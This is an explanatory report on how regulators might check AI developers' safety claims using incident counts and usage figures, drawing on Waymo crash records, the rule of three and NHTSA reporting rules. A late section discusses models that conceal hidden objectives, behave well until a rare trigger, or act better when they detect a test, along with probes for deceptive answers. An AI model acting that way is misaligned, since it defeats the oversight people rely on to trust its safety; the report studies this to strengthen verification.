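# Using non-proprietary data summaries held by regulators to verify AI developers' safety claims

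## Safety claims, data summaries and what regulators hold

AI developers often make public claims about how safe their systems are in everyday use. Regulators and outside researchers can seldom check these claims because the developers hold most of the evidence. One proposal is for developers to give regulators summary figures on how a system operates, such as how much people use it and how often and how badly it goes wrong, while keeping the system itself secret. How far such figures can confirm or refute a safety claim is an open question, and the answer varies a good deal with the kind of claim.

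In September 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, announced that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles and had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. The comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

To check this, an outsider would need the numbers behind a comparison that Waymo says "boils down to 4 simple counts": crashes and miles for its own cars, and crashes and miles for human drivers. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77. Over the full distance, that is roughly 180 crashes against a little over 1,020. Waymo's crash count rests on reports it must file with the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, under the Standing General Order, a 2021 order that makes companies report crashes involving driving automation. The mileage for its cars comes from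 Waymo itself. The two human counts come from state crash and mileage records, which Waymo's researchers adjust to match the places where its cars drive.

An outsider can trace three of the four counts to a government source, although Waymo supplied one of those three, and has to rely on the company for the fourth, its mileage. That reliance matters less for this claim because Waymo would have to have overstated its mileage more than fivefold for the two crash rates to be equal. A company claiming a 10% improvement would have a much smaller margin for error.

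Waymo's announcement is a safety claim, which is a developer's statement about how often, how badly or under what conditions its system causes harm. The four counts are a data summary, which consists of counts, rates or short structured records drawn from a system's operation, without the model, its code or its training data. The underlying records are the logs, incident files and complaints from which somebody compiled the summary. Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could have occurred, measured in miles for a taxi, conversations for a chatbot, and tasks for an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step work on its own). A count of incidents is hard to interpret without knowing the exposure, since a company that doubles its fleet will probably report more crashes even if its cars drive a little better.

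Holding a data summary is different from having model access, which is permission to query, test or inspect the AI model itself. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists outside access to models and outside access to user logs as two separate unsolved problems. The separation is sensible because a tester with model access can find out what a chatbot answers when someone asks it for dangerous advice, but not how often people ask. A regulator with a data summary can generally learn how often people ask, but not what the chatbot answers.

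### What "non-proprietary" covers

A non-proprietary summary lets the developer keep private the model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine its behaviour), source code, training data and design. Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Benefit*, divide what a self-driving test vehicle records into raw sensor data, from cameras, radar and the like, and data that the software infers, such as which objects it has recognised and where they are heading. Companies often use proprietary algorithms for the inference, so a rival could learn something about how the software works from the inferred data, but almost nothing from a count of crashes and a count of miles.

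The counts can still be commercially sensitive. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) lists figures that governments might request and notes the drawbacks of each. Usage broken down by industry, region or purpose could show competitors where the gaps in the market are. Even the tools that an application calls may be proprietary information. The paper's objection to total usage is that the figure is coarse.

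Testing a safety claim often requires the breakdown. Suppose a developer says that its chatbot rarely gives harmful medical advice. The rate of harm should be measured against the number of medical conversations. Measuring it against all conversations, most of them about something else, would make almost any rate of medical harm look tiny. The developer therefore has a commercial reason to withhold the number needed to test its claim.

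Companies differ in how they treat such numbers. Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage by city, from 92 million miles in Phoenix down to under 9 million in Atlanta, and any competitor can infer the size of each local business from that. The chief research officer of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has said he hopes other companies will follow. Stein and colleagues add that limited publication might help competition. It seems safest to read "non-proprietary" as describing what a summary leaves out. The contents may still be useful to a rival, and whether the law lets an agency keep them secret is a separate question.

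### Are the figures true, and do they support the claim?

The idea of checking developers' claims in an organised way owes much to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report by a large group from universities, research institutes and AI companies. By then many companies had published ethical principles, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether the companies followed them. The report proposed that developers make "verifiable claims", meaning statements precise enough to be false, whose truth people can assess using evidence and argument. One of its opening examples was a regulator wondering what standard to compare a self-driving car company's safety claims against.

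Brundage and colleagues had already suggested several parts of the later proposal for data summaries. They wanted outside auditors to have privileged access to private information. They also wanted developers to share incidents through a neutral third party, which would sign a non-disclosure agreement and remove identifying details. They acknowledged that some important claims can't be verified at all, and that many claims companies make are too vague to assess with the information available.

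The report also used a scheme from aviation, nuclear power and defence, where engineers who argue that something is safe set out a claim, the evidence for it, and the argument that connects the two. Anyone checking a data summary can go wrong on either the evidence or the argument, so they need to ask whether the reported figures are true and, if they are, whether they support the claim.

Figures can be wrong because someone entered a wrong number, but missing events are more troublesome. The capture rate is the share of actual events that appear in the reported data. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company that regularly shares incidents gives some evidence that it finds and acknowledges them, but that further mechanisms would be needed to show that it shares them all. How serious the problem of missing events is depends on the system. A car's sensors register a collision whether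 or not anyone complains, while a chatbot company has no comparable way to learn that a user followed bad advice and came to harm a week later.

The second question gets less attention but matters just as much to whether a claim is sound. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that people regularly treat data that a regulator collected for monitoring as if they were designed for comparing systems. Its example is California's disengagement reports, in which companies testing self-driving cars recorded how far they drove and how often the automated system disengaged. Companies chose different vehicles, routes and test strategies, so a company with few disengagements may have had better software or may have driven on easier roads. A ranking of companies based on these reports could therefore be worthless even if every number in them were correct.

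Lin and colleagues sort such failures into four kinds:

- The event counted isn't the thing claimed (disengagements are not the same as danger).
- The exposure is missing, or differs between the systems compared.
- The conditions of use are narrower than the claim.
- The process of recording differs between companies, so that one with better sensors or stricter rules appears worse.

The last of these overlaps with the question of truth, since a count that omits events is wrong as a count of what happened. Waymo's case illustrates the third. The cities where Waymo operates have no appreciable snowfall, so its 270 million miles can't support a claim about driving in snow, however accurately it recorded them. Waymo uses the crash comparison to claim that its cars have fewer crashes than human drivers in the same areas. It relies on a separate internal process and a formal safety case for the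 further claim that its cars are safe enough to release.

The two questions also require different information. A regulator needs either the underlying records or a second source that the developer doesn't control to find out whether the figures are true. A careful description of what the developer counted, over what use and compared with what, often helps a great deal in judging whether the figures support the claim. A developer can usually supply that description without revealing trade secrets, so it has little excuse for leaving it out.

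### Who holds the data

Whether a second source exists depends on how many companies stand between the model and the person using it. Stein and colleagues distinguish the developer, which trains the model; the host, which runs it on servers and answers requests; and the application provider, which builds the product people see. OpenAI fills all three roles for ChatGPT. Duolingo is the application provider for Duolingo Max, a language-learning product built on OpenAI's GPT-4.

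If a learner using Duolingo Max receives a harmful answer, no single party has all the information about what happened. OpenAI, as host, processed the request and the reply. Duolingo knows what the learner was using the product for and would probably receive any complaint first. Only the learner knows whether any harm followed. Contracts and customs keep this information separate. Application providers and users often expect privacy from the host, though hosts may still process usage data in anonymous form for safety monitoring.

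Sometimes the company that hosts a model, rather than its developer, holds the usage data. Microsoft hosts Mistral Large, a model made by the French developer Mistral, on its Azure servers, and it holds the request counts for use that passes through Azure. A regulator that wrote only to Mistral could receive a safety claim but no exposure figure to compare it with.

Basic exposure data already exist for hosted models because hosts charge for use. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems while they run, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon's Bedrock service and Google's Vertex AI all measure usage in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. The provider bills for each request and keeps a record of it, and the customer receives a copy. Bedrock, which resells access to other companies' models, also has its own billing data. These records should help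 regulators check whether a usage figure is true, since two parties with opposed financial interests hold the same number. They help less in judging whether the figure supports a safety claim, because a token count doesn't distinguish a request for a poem from a request about a drug overdose.

Billing records also don't cover people who are harmed by a system they never use. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, gives the example of recruiters who let GPT-4 screen job applications, where the system might reject people because of their names. An applicant who doesn't know that AI was involved is unlikely to complain about it, so the harm may not appear in anyone's incident records.

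Openly released models are harder to track because anyone can download the weights and run them. Many users will still go through a cloud company, which then acts as host and holds usage data as before. But businesses and private individuals can also run the model on their own machines, and as Stein and colleagues note, the hosts are then so many and so small that collecting usage data at scale becomes difficult. The developer therefore doesn't know how much the model is used. It may hear of incidents, but it can't calculate an incident rate, and neither can a regulator that depends on the developer for figures.

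At the other extreme, a company uses a system only in-house, so the developer, host, application provider and user are all the same organisation. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the result as circular, because regulators need to know what systems exist and how the company uses them before they can establish that they have authority over them, but they can't demand that information without that authority.

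In most of these arrangements, the company with the most complete exposure data also has a stake in the result. Lin and colleagues ask for openness about definitions and methods, and for independent replication where feasible. They don't conclude that the company's analyses are invalid, and they accept that in many cases nobody else could do a meaningful one.

### What reaches regulators

Until recently, governments gathered most of their information about AI models before release. The AI safety institutes of the UK and the US, for instance, signed voluntary agreements with leading developers to test models before launch. Stein and colleagues argued in 2024 that information from before release was not enough, because harm arises from how people use a system and because connecting a model to other tools can extend its abilities in ways that are hard to predict. They wanted governments to collect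 data on usage and incidents after release and to link the two sets of data, and they drew up a first list of figures to request.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended an adverse event reporting system for AI, similar to those for medical complications and equipment failures, partly to narrow the gap between what companies and government know. It left open the central questions of which events to report, in what detail, and by whom, and who should see individual reports rather than aggregated statistics. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which assesses how transparent developers are, includes indicators for the amount and nature of model usage and for the monitoring of risks after deployment.

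*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the European Union's AI Act still relies largely on what companies report before a product reaches the market. Some of the Act's duties apply afterwards, but companies can generally meet the requirement to update their risk assessments through periodic reports. Authorities may therefore hold information that was accurate when they received it but misses the system's most consequential effects in use.

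Even where reporting after release is well established, a regulator may lack the data to calculate how often incidents occur. NHTSA has required companies to report automated-driving crashes since 2021, but the companies hold the mileage data. As *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) notes, nobody can calculate crashes per mile from NHTSA's data alone.

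## What summary figures can and cannot establish

A regulator that has an incident count and a measure of exposure can divide the first by the second to get an event rate. If a chatbot company reports 100 severe failures in 50 million conversations, the rate is two per million. If the count is complete, that rate is accurate for those conversations. But safety claims are usually about how often the system tends to fail, which the observed rate only estimates, because chance affects how many failures occur in any one period.

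### Rates, counts and chance

Statisticians usually describe such counts with the Poisson distribution. If the expected number of events is m, the probability of seeing exactly k is e^(−m) × m^k / k!. The formula assumes that events happen independently and at a steady rate. Under those assumptions, the typical scatter in a count is the square root of the expected number. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the event rate (the range of rates compatible with the data at that level) is the count plus or minus 1.96 times its square root, all divided by the exposure.

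For 100 failures in 50 million conversations, the interval runs from 1.6 to 2.4 per million. Four failures in 2 million conversations would give the same rate of two per million, but the small count would widen the interval to about 0.5 to 5 per million (by a more exact method than the square-root formula). A company with only four failures could report two per million in good faith when its true rate was four per million.

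The square-root formula can't be used when no failures have been observed. It gives zero plus or minus zero, which would mean the system never fails. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), a paper on clinical studies, notes that the usual approximations don't work in this situation and that researchers commonly report no interval.

### When the count is zero

There is a simple way to get an upper limit from a clean record. Let p be the chance of failure in a single use. The chance of no failure in n independent uses is then (1 − p)^n. The largest p still compatible with a clean record, at the 95% level, is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

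(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. After n uses without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3 in n.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand published the rule in a medical journal in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied it to claims by some fellow surgeons of zero deaths or even zero complications in keyhole surgery. They collected published series of appendix and gallbladder operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major injury to a blood vessel. The upper limit for the rate of that outcome ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series. They thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend an operation as the method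 of choice based on one such series.

Suppose an AI developer claims fewer than one severe failure per 10 million conversations. If n conversations contain no severe failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/n, so the developer needs 30 million conversations without one to support the claim. One failure doesn't refute the claim, but it raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n and the requirement to 47 million conversations.

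All this assumes that every failure reaches the report. If the capture rate is c, failures appear in the data at a rate of c × p, and the upper limit becomes 3/(c × n). The developer then needs 150 million conversations with no reported failure at a capture rate of 20%, and 3 billion at 1%. The capture rate can't be worked out from the summary, because a report shows zero failures both when none occurred and when nobody noticed them. Estimating it requires another record of the same failures.

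The independence assumption is also doubtful. A trick for getting around a chatbot's filters can spread online in an afternoon, so failures may come in bursts, and 30 million conversations from a quiet month would then be weak evidence of the failure rate in a bad month. Conversations by the same person also tend to resemble each other. Both problems make the true uncertainty larger than the formula's estimate.

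Some statisticians also dislike the rule because a deliberately cautious upper limit can distort later calculations that use it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for a Bayesian approach, in which the analyst starts from a distribution representing what people already know about the risk and updates it with the data. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* similarly objects that the pessimism compounds when people combine limits. For example, if a developer reports zero failures in each of ten categories, adding the ten limits gives 30/n, although the same data show zero failures in total and so support a limit of 3/n.

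The objection is sound when a regulator has to compare systems or add up risks. A new company with a million clean conversations has an upper limit 30 times higher than a rival with 30 million, but that is not evidence that its product is more dangerous. For checking a developer's claim, the rule of three still seems the better default, because the prior knowledge would come largely from the developer's own tests and earlier products, and the regulator is usually trying to find out how far to trust those.

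### How many miles would be enough?

The best-known application of this reasoning to AI concerns cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. They used US figures for human drivers in 2013 and asked three questions at 95% confidence.

| What the driving has to show | Deaths (humans: 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (humans: 77) | Reported crashes (humans: 190) |
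|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| Rate 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

The top row applies the rule of three again, since three divided by 1.09 per 100 million miles is 275 million miles. This figure depends on the confidence level required. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, and at that level the same formula gives only about 64 million miles.

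For the middle row, the half-width of the interval as a fraction of the rate is 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of deaths, so reducing it to 20% takes (1.96/0.2)², or 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles. The bottom row is harder because a test has to avoid both declaring an improvement that isn't there and missing one that is. With 5 billion miles, a fleet that was 20% safer would have a 50% chance of passing. A 5% improvement would require 215 billion miles.

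Kalra and Paddock imagined a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. The fleet would take 12.5 years to drive the smallest mileage in the deaths column and about 500 years to drive the largest. They concluded that developers can't establish safety by test-driving alone, and that the problem gets worse as the cars get better, because there are fewer events to count.

This argument was about testing before release, not operating data in general. In her testimony to Congress, *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Kalra (2017) said that safety could probably be demonstrated readily once many people used the cars. A participant in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion among safety engineers, calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years.

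Waymo's 270 million miles already far exceed every figure in the injury and crash columns. They fall just short of the smallest figure for deaths, which applies only to a fleet with no deaths. The comparison is rough because the RAND benchmarks are national averages and don't reflect conditions on the streets where Waymo drives. Still, it suggests that counts and mileage are now enough to test claims about injuries from robotaxis, but that testing claims about deaths will take much longer.

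A popular chatbot can reach 30 million conversations quickly, so the obstacle is usually the capture rate rather than exposure.

The benchmark in a comparison can also be wrong. Kalra and Paddock cite a study suggesting that people fail to report many injuries and an even larger share of crashes. They put the true human crash rate at perhaps 382 per 100 million miles, twice the reported rate. A self-driving car that logs every minor collision would look worse than it should against the reported rate. Human driving also changes over time, and the US traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as known and fixed, and they say that accounting for its uncertainty would raise the required mileage further.

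### Totals and groups

The calculations so far treat every conversation or mile as equally risky. But some uses are much riskier than others, so a total depends on the mix of uses. The table below gives invented figures for two chatbots. Offices mostly buy chatbot A, and schools mostly buy chatbot B.

| Users | A: conversations | A: severe failures | A: per million | B: conversations | B: severe failures | B: per million |
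|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 90 million | 180 | 2.0 | 20 million | 20 | 1.0 |
| Under-18s | 10 million | 200 | 20.0 | 80 million | 800 | 10.0 |
| All users | 100 million | 380 | 3.8 | 100 million | 820 | 8.2 |

Chatbot A's overall rate of 3.8 per million does not show that it fails children ten times as often as adults. The overall rates also rank the two products in the wrong order. A's rate is less than half of B's, yet A fails both adults and children twice as often as B does. A's overall rate is lower only because few children use it. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

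The usual remedy is to apply each product's group rates to the same mixture of users. If half of each product's users were adults and half were children, A would have 11 failures per million and B 5.5. Anyone can do this calculation, but it requires the group figures rather than the totals.

Breaking the figures down by group makes them less precise. A developer that wants to claim fewer than one severe failure per 10 million conversations for children needs 30 million conversations with children that contain no severe failures, and a small group may never supply that many. A regulator can also only ask for figures on the groups it has thought of. If the failures are concentrated among people who use the chatbot late at night, a split by age won't reveal it.

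### The evaluation contract

Differences in the mix of users between products are one example of a broader problem. Lin and colleagues call the four failures listed earlier mismatches of construct (the event counted), of exposure, of domain (the conditions of use), and of capture and governance.

Using a count of events to support a safety claim assumes a link between the two, and somebody has to test that assumption. For example, a count of a chatbot's harmful replies may be nearly complete and still be a poor measure of harm, because most people may ignore the replies and a few may act on them.

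Whether a failure rate rises or falls can depend on the exposure measure. If people keep using a product for longer and have more conversations each, failures per user can rise even as failures per conversation fall.

Lin and colleagues regard the domain, meaning the conditions of use, as part of a developer's claim. "Our chatbot rarely gives dangerous advice" is incomplete until the developer says to whom, in which languages and in which products. This view is stricter than is usual in machine learning, where researchers often treat a change in conditions as a technical problem for the system to overcome.

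Whoever controls how data is recorded shapes the evidence. An operator may define the event categories, pick the baseline for comparison and decide which internal measurements to release. A company with twenty categories of incident can publish only the three that improved without stating anything false. Regulators also introduce distortions. NHTSA's crash data can contain several reports of one crash, and California has changed its reporting rules, so a trend that spans the change may partly reflect the new rules.

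Lin and colleagues propose that the parties settle these matters in advance in what they call an evaluation contract, a written specification of the assumptions under which the data count as evidence for a particular claim. The order of work matters. People commonly start from the data they happen to have and ask what it shows, whereas under a contract they start from the claim and work out what data it needs. For the claim of fewer than one severe failure per 10 million conversations, a contract might look like this:

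| Term | What it settles | Possible wording for the chatbot claim |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Which event stands for the harm | A reply that gives usable instructions for serious self-injury, whether or not anyone acts on it |
| Exposure | What the rate is per | Conversations that touch on health or distress, reported alongside all conversations |
| Domain | Where the claim applies | The consumer app, in English, with adults and under-18s separate |
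| Capture | How failures get into the data | An automatic filter with a measured miss rate, plus user complaints |
| Governance | Who controls the analysis | A regulator approves the definitions beforehand, and an outside body can repeat the count |

Lin and colleagues want this done before a product launches, because a company that didn't record exposure or the circumstances of failures from the start may be unable to reconstruct them. They say the contract is only a concept that they haven't tried on a working system, and that how well it transfers from cars to other AI needs more research. The contract also can't correct false numbers. Its main value for a regulator is probably that it stops a developer from choosing the definition after seeing the results.

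### Which claims summaries can reach

Even a well-specified summary is much more useful for checking some claims than others. The amount of data a regulator needs can also differ considerably depending on whether it is trying to support a claim or refute it.

| Claim | Can a summary support it? | Can a summary refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Observed harm occurs at a stated frequency | Yes, if exposure and capture rate are known | Yes |
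| The system stays within a numerical limit | Yes, after enough use | Yes, often much sooner |
| A safeguard reduces harm | Yes, if the comparison is fair | Yes, on the same condition |
| The system lacks a dangerous capability | No | Yes, with one confirmed case |
| The system has no hidden aims | No | Rarely |
| The next version will be safe | Weakly | Only once people use it |

Suppose the law allowed one severe failure per 10 million conversations. A developer would need 30 million conversations without a severe failure to show that it complies, but a regulator could show a breach with far fewer conversations. A system exactly at the limit would produce four or more severe failures in 10 million conversations only about 2% of the time, so four reports from that many conversations would be strong evidence of a breach.

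Missing events don't excuse the developer either, because if the capture rate is low, the true number is higher than four and the breach is worse. Under-reporting therefore weakens reassuring figures much more than alarming ones. A regulator that doubts the capture rate should be slower to accept a reassuring figure, but it can still act on an alarming one after removing duplicates and false reports.

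To show that a safeguard works, a developer needs two rates, one with the safeguard and one without. In 2017 NHTSA reported that Tesla cars equipped with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, had 40% fewer crashes serious enough to set off the airbags than earlier Teslas without it. Kalra pointed out to Congress that the agency had published neither the miles driven by each group nor the statistical significance, so nobody could judge the figure. She added that Teslas had covered a great many miles on Autopilot and the difference might well be real. Publishing the two mileage totals would have let others check whether the difference was more than chance.

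The figures wouldn't have shown that Autopilot was the cause, since newer cars and their drivers may differ in other ways. A software company can deal with this more easily than a car maker, by switching a safeguard on for a random half of its users and reporting the incident rate for each half. It would need to record incidents the same way in both halves, because a new filter that also logs more incidents can look like a failure even when it works.

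Summary figures can't establish that a model lacks a dangerous capability. A year without any AI-assisted poisonings might mean that the model can't help with poisoning, but it might equally mean that the filters caught every attempt or that nobody competent tried. The rule of three doesn't help, because it bounds how often something happens under present conditions of use, not what a determined person could get the model to do. One confirmed case, however, would show that the model can help with poisoning.

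Claims about what goes on inside a model, such as whether it has hidden aims, are even harder to verify with summary figures. A model that behaves well until some rare condition arises will have a spotless record until then, so more clean conversations under ordinary conditions provide almost no evidence that a model lacks such aims.

Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, defended the RAND calculation as straightforward classical inference, and noted that it assumes neither the system nor the way people use it changes. AI developers often change both. If that assumption is applied strictly, each update resets the count of clean conversations to zero, and a developer that updates monthly might never reach 30 million on one version.

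That seems too strict for a minor update and about right for a new model. The analyst has to judge how much of the old record carries over, and a Bayesian prior is useful because it requires them to state how much weight they give that record. A more direct method for cars is the "shadow" mode Kalra described, in which the new software makes driving decisions that the car doesn't carry out, and engineers compare them with what the human driver did. She noted that a company could use the same method to test a new automated system against its predecessor, though researchers still had to validate the approach. A count of disagreements per million miles would be a data summary about a version that hasn't yet driven anyone.

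### Do regulators need the model itself?

Summaries cannot establish several of the claims in the table, and some people conclude that regulators should examine the models themselves. *Certified Safe* (2024) makes a version of this argument that focuses on timing. It proposes approval regulation for the most capable AI models. Under this kind of regulation, which is used for aircraft and medicines, a company cannot sell a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments on the product itself. An AI developer would need authorisation before training a large model. The regulator would then list the requirements for release, and the developer would run experiments to show that the model meets each one.

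*Certified Safe* opens with a case from 1937, when an American company sold a liquid form of a common drug after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance. Nobody tested whether it was poisonous until doctors reported deaths. The liquid contained a chemical used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Incident reports revealed the problem, but a single toxicity test before sale would have revealed it without the deaths. When harms are severe and sudden, a regulator that waits for enough incidents to calculate a reliable rate will act too late.

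The experiments are the weak point. Drug toxicity tests are well understood, but *Certified Safe* itself says the main obstacles include the difficulty of listing the requirements a safe model must meet and of designing reliable experiments to show that it meets them.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, accept that behavioural tests can adequately show that a model has a capability or put bounds on bias. They argue that such tests cannot show the absence of deception or hidden objectives, because a model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same record as a model that never had one. They call a safety claim "fragile" if independent parties can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence doesn't have the structure to support the conclusion. A summary that only the developer can compile would be fragile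 for the first reason, even if it is true.

Seth and Sankarapu's remedy is evidence from inside the model, such as the output of a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They also cite an exercise in which teams with tools for reading a model's internals were better at finding a hidden objective planted in it than a team with less access. In both cases the researchers had access that independent checkers don't normally get. Seth and Sankarapu suggest that checkers work inside sealed computing environments to keep the developer's weights private, but they think this is currently practical only for models well below the largest size.

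They also acknowledge that a probe might give consistent results without measuring the property that matters, so that internal evidence merely looks more rigorous. They consider this the strongest objection to their proposal. They propose combining three methods in a voluntary pilot. If that fails, they say, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to prove. They would also revise their position if evaluators began routinely using behaviour alone to catch hidden objectives before release.

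Verifying claims about capability requires some access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that testing the public product isn't enough, because its safeguards can obscure what the underlying model can do and limits on the number of queries may prevent a statistically meaningful result. The paper distinguishes black-box access, where the tester sees only the answers, from grey-box access to some of the internals and white-box access to all of them. With more access, testers miss fewer capabilities, but the risks also grow. A tester with a version of the model that never refuses could misuse it, and even partial access to internals can allow someone to work out details of the design. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with controls that other industries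 already use. Testers also have little time; two outside organisations had less than a week to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A test of a model doesn't measure harm in use. Kalra compared it to a driving test, which shows that a person can perform certain manoeuvres but doesn't prove that they will drive safely. The failure rate in a test also depends on which questions the tester chooses, and access to the model doesn't show how often people ask those questions. Seth and Sankarapu themselves cite research in which models distinguished tests from real deployment, which is another reason to monitor real use. A model that behaves better when it detects a test could pass every test and still cause incidents that appear in the figures. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that medicines and aircraft regulators also put considerable effort into monitoring after approval.

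Usage summaries and test results can be combined to estimate how often a model gives dangerous answers. Suppose a usage summary shows that one conversation in 10,000 concerns overdoses, and a tester puts 3,000 realistic overdose questions to the model without getting a dangerous answer. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that the model fails on at most one such question in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives at most one dangerous overdose answer per 10 million conversations. The earlier example needed 30 million conversations without an incident to reach the same bound, and this method doesn't depend on anyone reporting incidents. However, the bound covers only overdoses, and it holds only if the test questions resemble what people really ask and the developer's figure of one in 10,000 is right.

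Advocates of model access are right that regulators need it to verify claims about dangerous capabilities, and about new models generally, because a system that nobody has used has no usage data to report. They are also right that summaries can't rule out hidden aims, although it's unclear whether anyone with full access can do so yet. But claims about how often a deployed system causes harm, whether it stays within a limit and whether a safeguard works require evidence from use, and a regulator with the right counts could judge many of these claims without seeing the model.

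## Robotaxi crash records as a test of developers' claims

Checks based on counts are best developed for robotaxis. Researchers outside Waymo have used crash and mileage records to test its claim that its cars crash less often than human drivers, and the results have supported it. But the researchers first had to judge hundreds of crash reports one by one. Without that step, Waymo's cars would have appeared to crash more often than human drivers.

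### What the Standing General Order collects

The Standing General Order binds only the companies that NHTSA has served with it, 106 of them in May 2026. It covers automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, which do all the driving under set conditions, and driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a person supervises. A company must report certain crashes on public roads if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, even if it handed control to a human at the last moment. The duty applies however the company learns of the crash, including from a lawsuit or a news story, and even if it hasn't verified the information.

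Until 2025, robotaxi operators had to report almost any physical contact, however slight. NHTSA's third amendment to the order, which took effect on 16 June 2025, narrowed this duty. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) sets out what a robotaxi operator must now report:

- Within five days, any crash in which somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.
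- By the 15th of the following month, any other crash with property damage if the company expects the damage to exceed $1,000, if its car was the only vehicle involved, or if its car hit another vehicle or object.

Under the amendment, an operator no longer has to tell NHTSA when another driver bumps a waiting robotaxi and does $500 of damage. The amendment also eliminated most duplicate reports of the same crash by different companies, and companies no longer have to file a monthly report when they have had no crashes.

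These changes make the data tidier but slightly harder to check. The company now estimates the damage itself, and outsiders never see the crashes it leaves out because it estimated the damage at under $1,000. A month without reports can mean that a company had no crashes or that it failed to file.

The order doesn't require companies to report mileage. When NHTSA consulted on renewing it in 2026, it declined to add mileage, saying that the order is an early-warning system for defects and that investigators can ask for mileage when they need it. It also declined to require independent verification, which it thought would delay reports. Instead, NHTSA checks police reports, news stories and consumer complaints for crashes that companies should have reported.

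NHTSA's plan to turn the order into a permanent rule is running late. According to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving*, the agency first intended to publish a proposal in November 2025; the order was then due to expire in April 2026. In May 2026 NHTSA was still planning the rule and asked for approval to keep collecting reports under the existing order for three more years. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), a November round-up, lists proposals on tyres and lighting but none on crash reporting.

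The order looks less likely to be repealed than it did in late 2024. Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes* describes how Donald Trump's transition team recommended repealing it at that time. In its September 2026 strategy, summarised in Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles*, the transport department promises that oversight of crash reporting will continue.

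### From 1,692 records to 64 crashes

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers in four cities between 2021 and 2024. US car insurers fund the IIHS. Much of the work was narrowing companies' reports to crashes that resemble those in police records.

| What remained after each step | Number |
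|---|---|
| Records filed for July 2021 to December 2024 | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents | 977 |
| Real crashes on public roads with the automation engaged | 736 |
| Crashes that a person would, or might, have reported to police | 159 |
| Those involving Waymo cars | 89 |
| Those involving Waymo cars with no human driver | 64 |

Companies had filed updates to their own reports, and sometimes two companies had reported the same crash, as General Motors and its robotaxi subsidiary Cruise both did. Merging these reports left 977 incidents. The paper then excluded 88 incidents that happened off public roads, 107 in which a person was driving, and 76 that weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. Some incidents fell into more than one of these groups, so the total removed was 239. Two more reports had too little text to judge.

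The step from 736 to 159 deals with a mismatch between the two sets of records. Robotaxi companies had to report every scrape, whereas people often don't report crashes. One official estimate is that drivers failed to tell the police about more than half of US crashes in 2019, including about a third of those with injuries. The study therefore used the companies' short written descriptions of each crash to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side.

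An airbag deployment always made a crash reportable, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene generally didn't. Two of the three authors had to agree on each crash, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They classified 80 of the 736 crashes as reportable and 79 as possibly reportable, and kept both groups, which made up 22% of the total.

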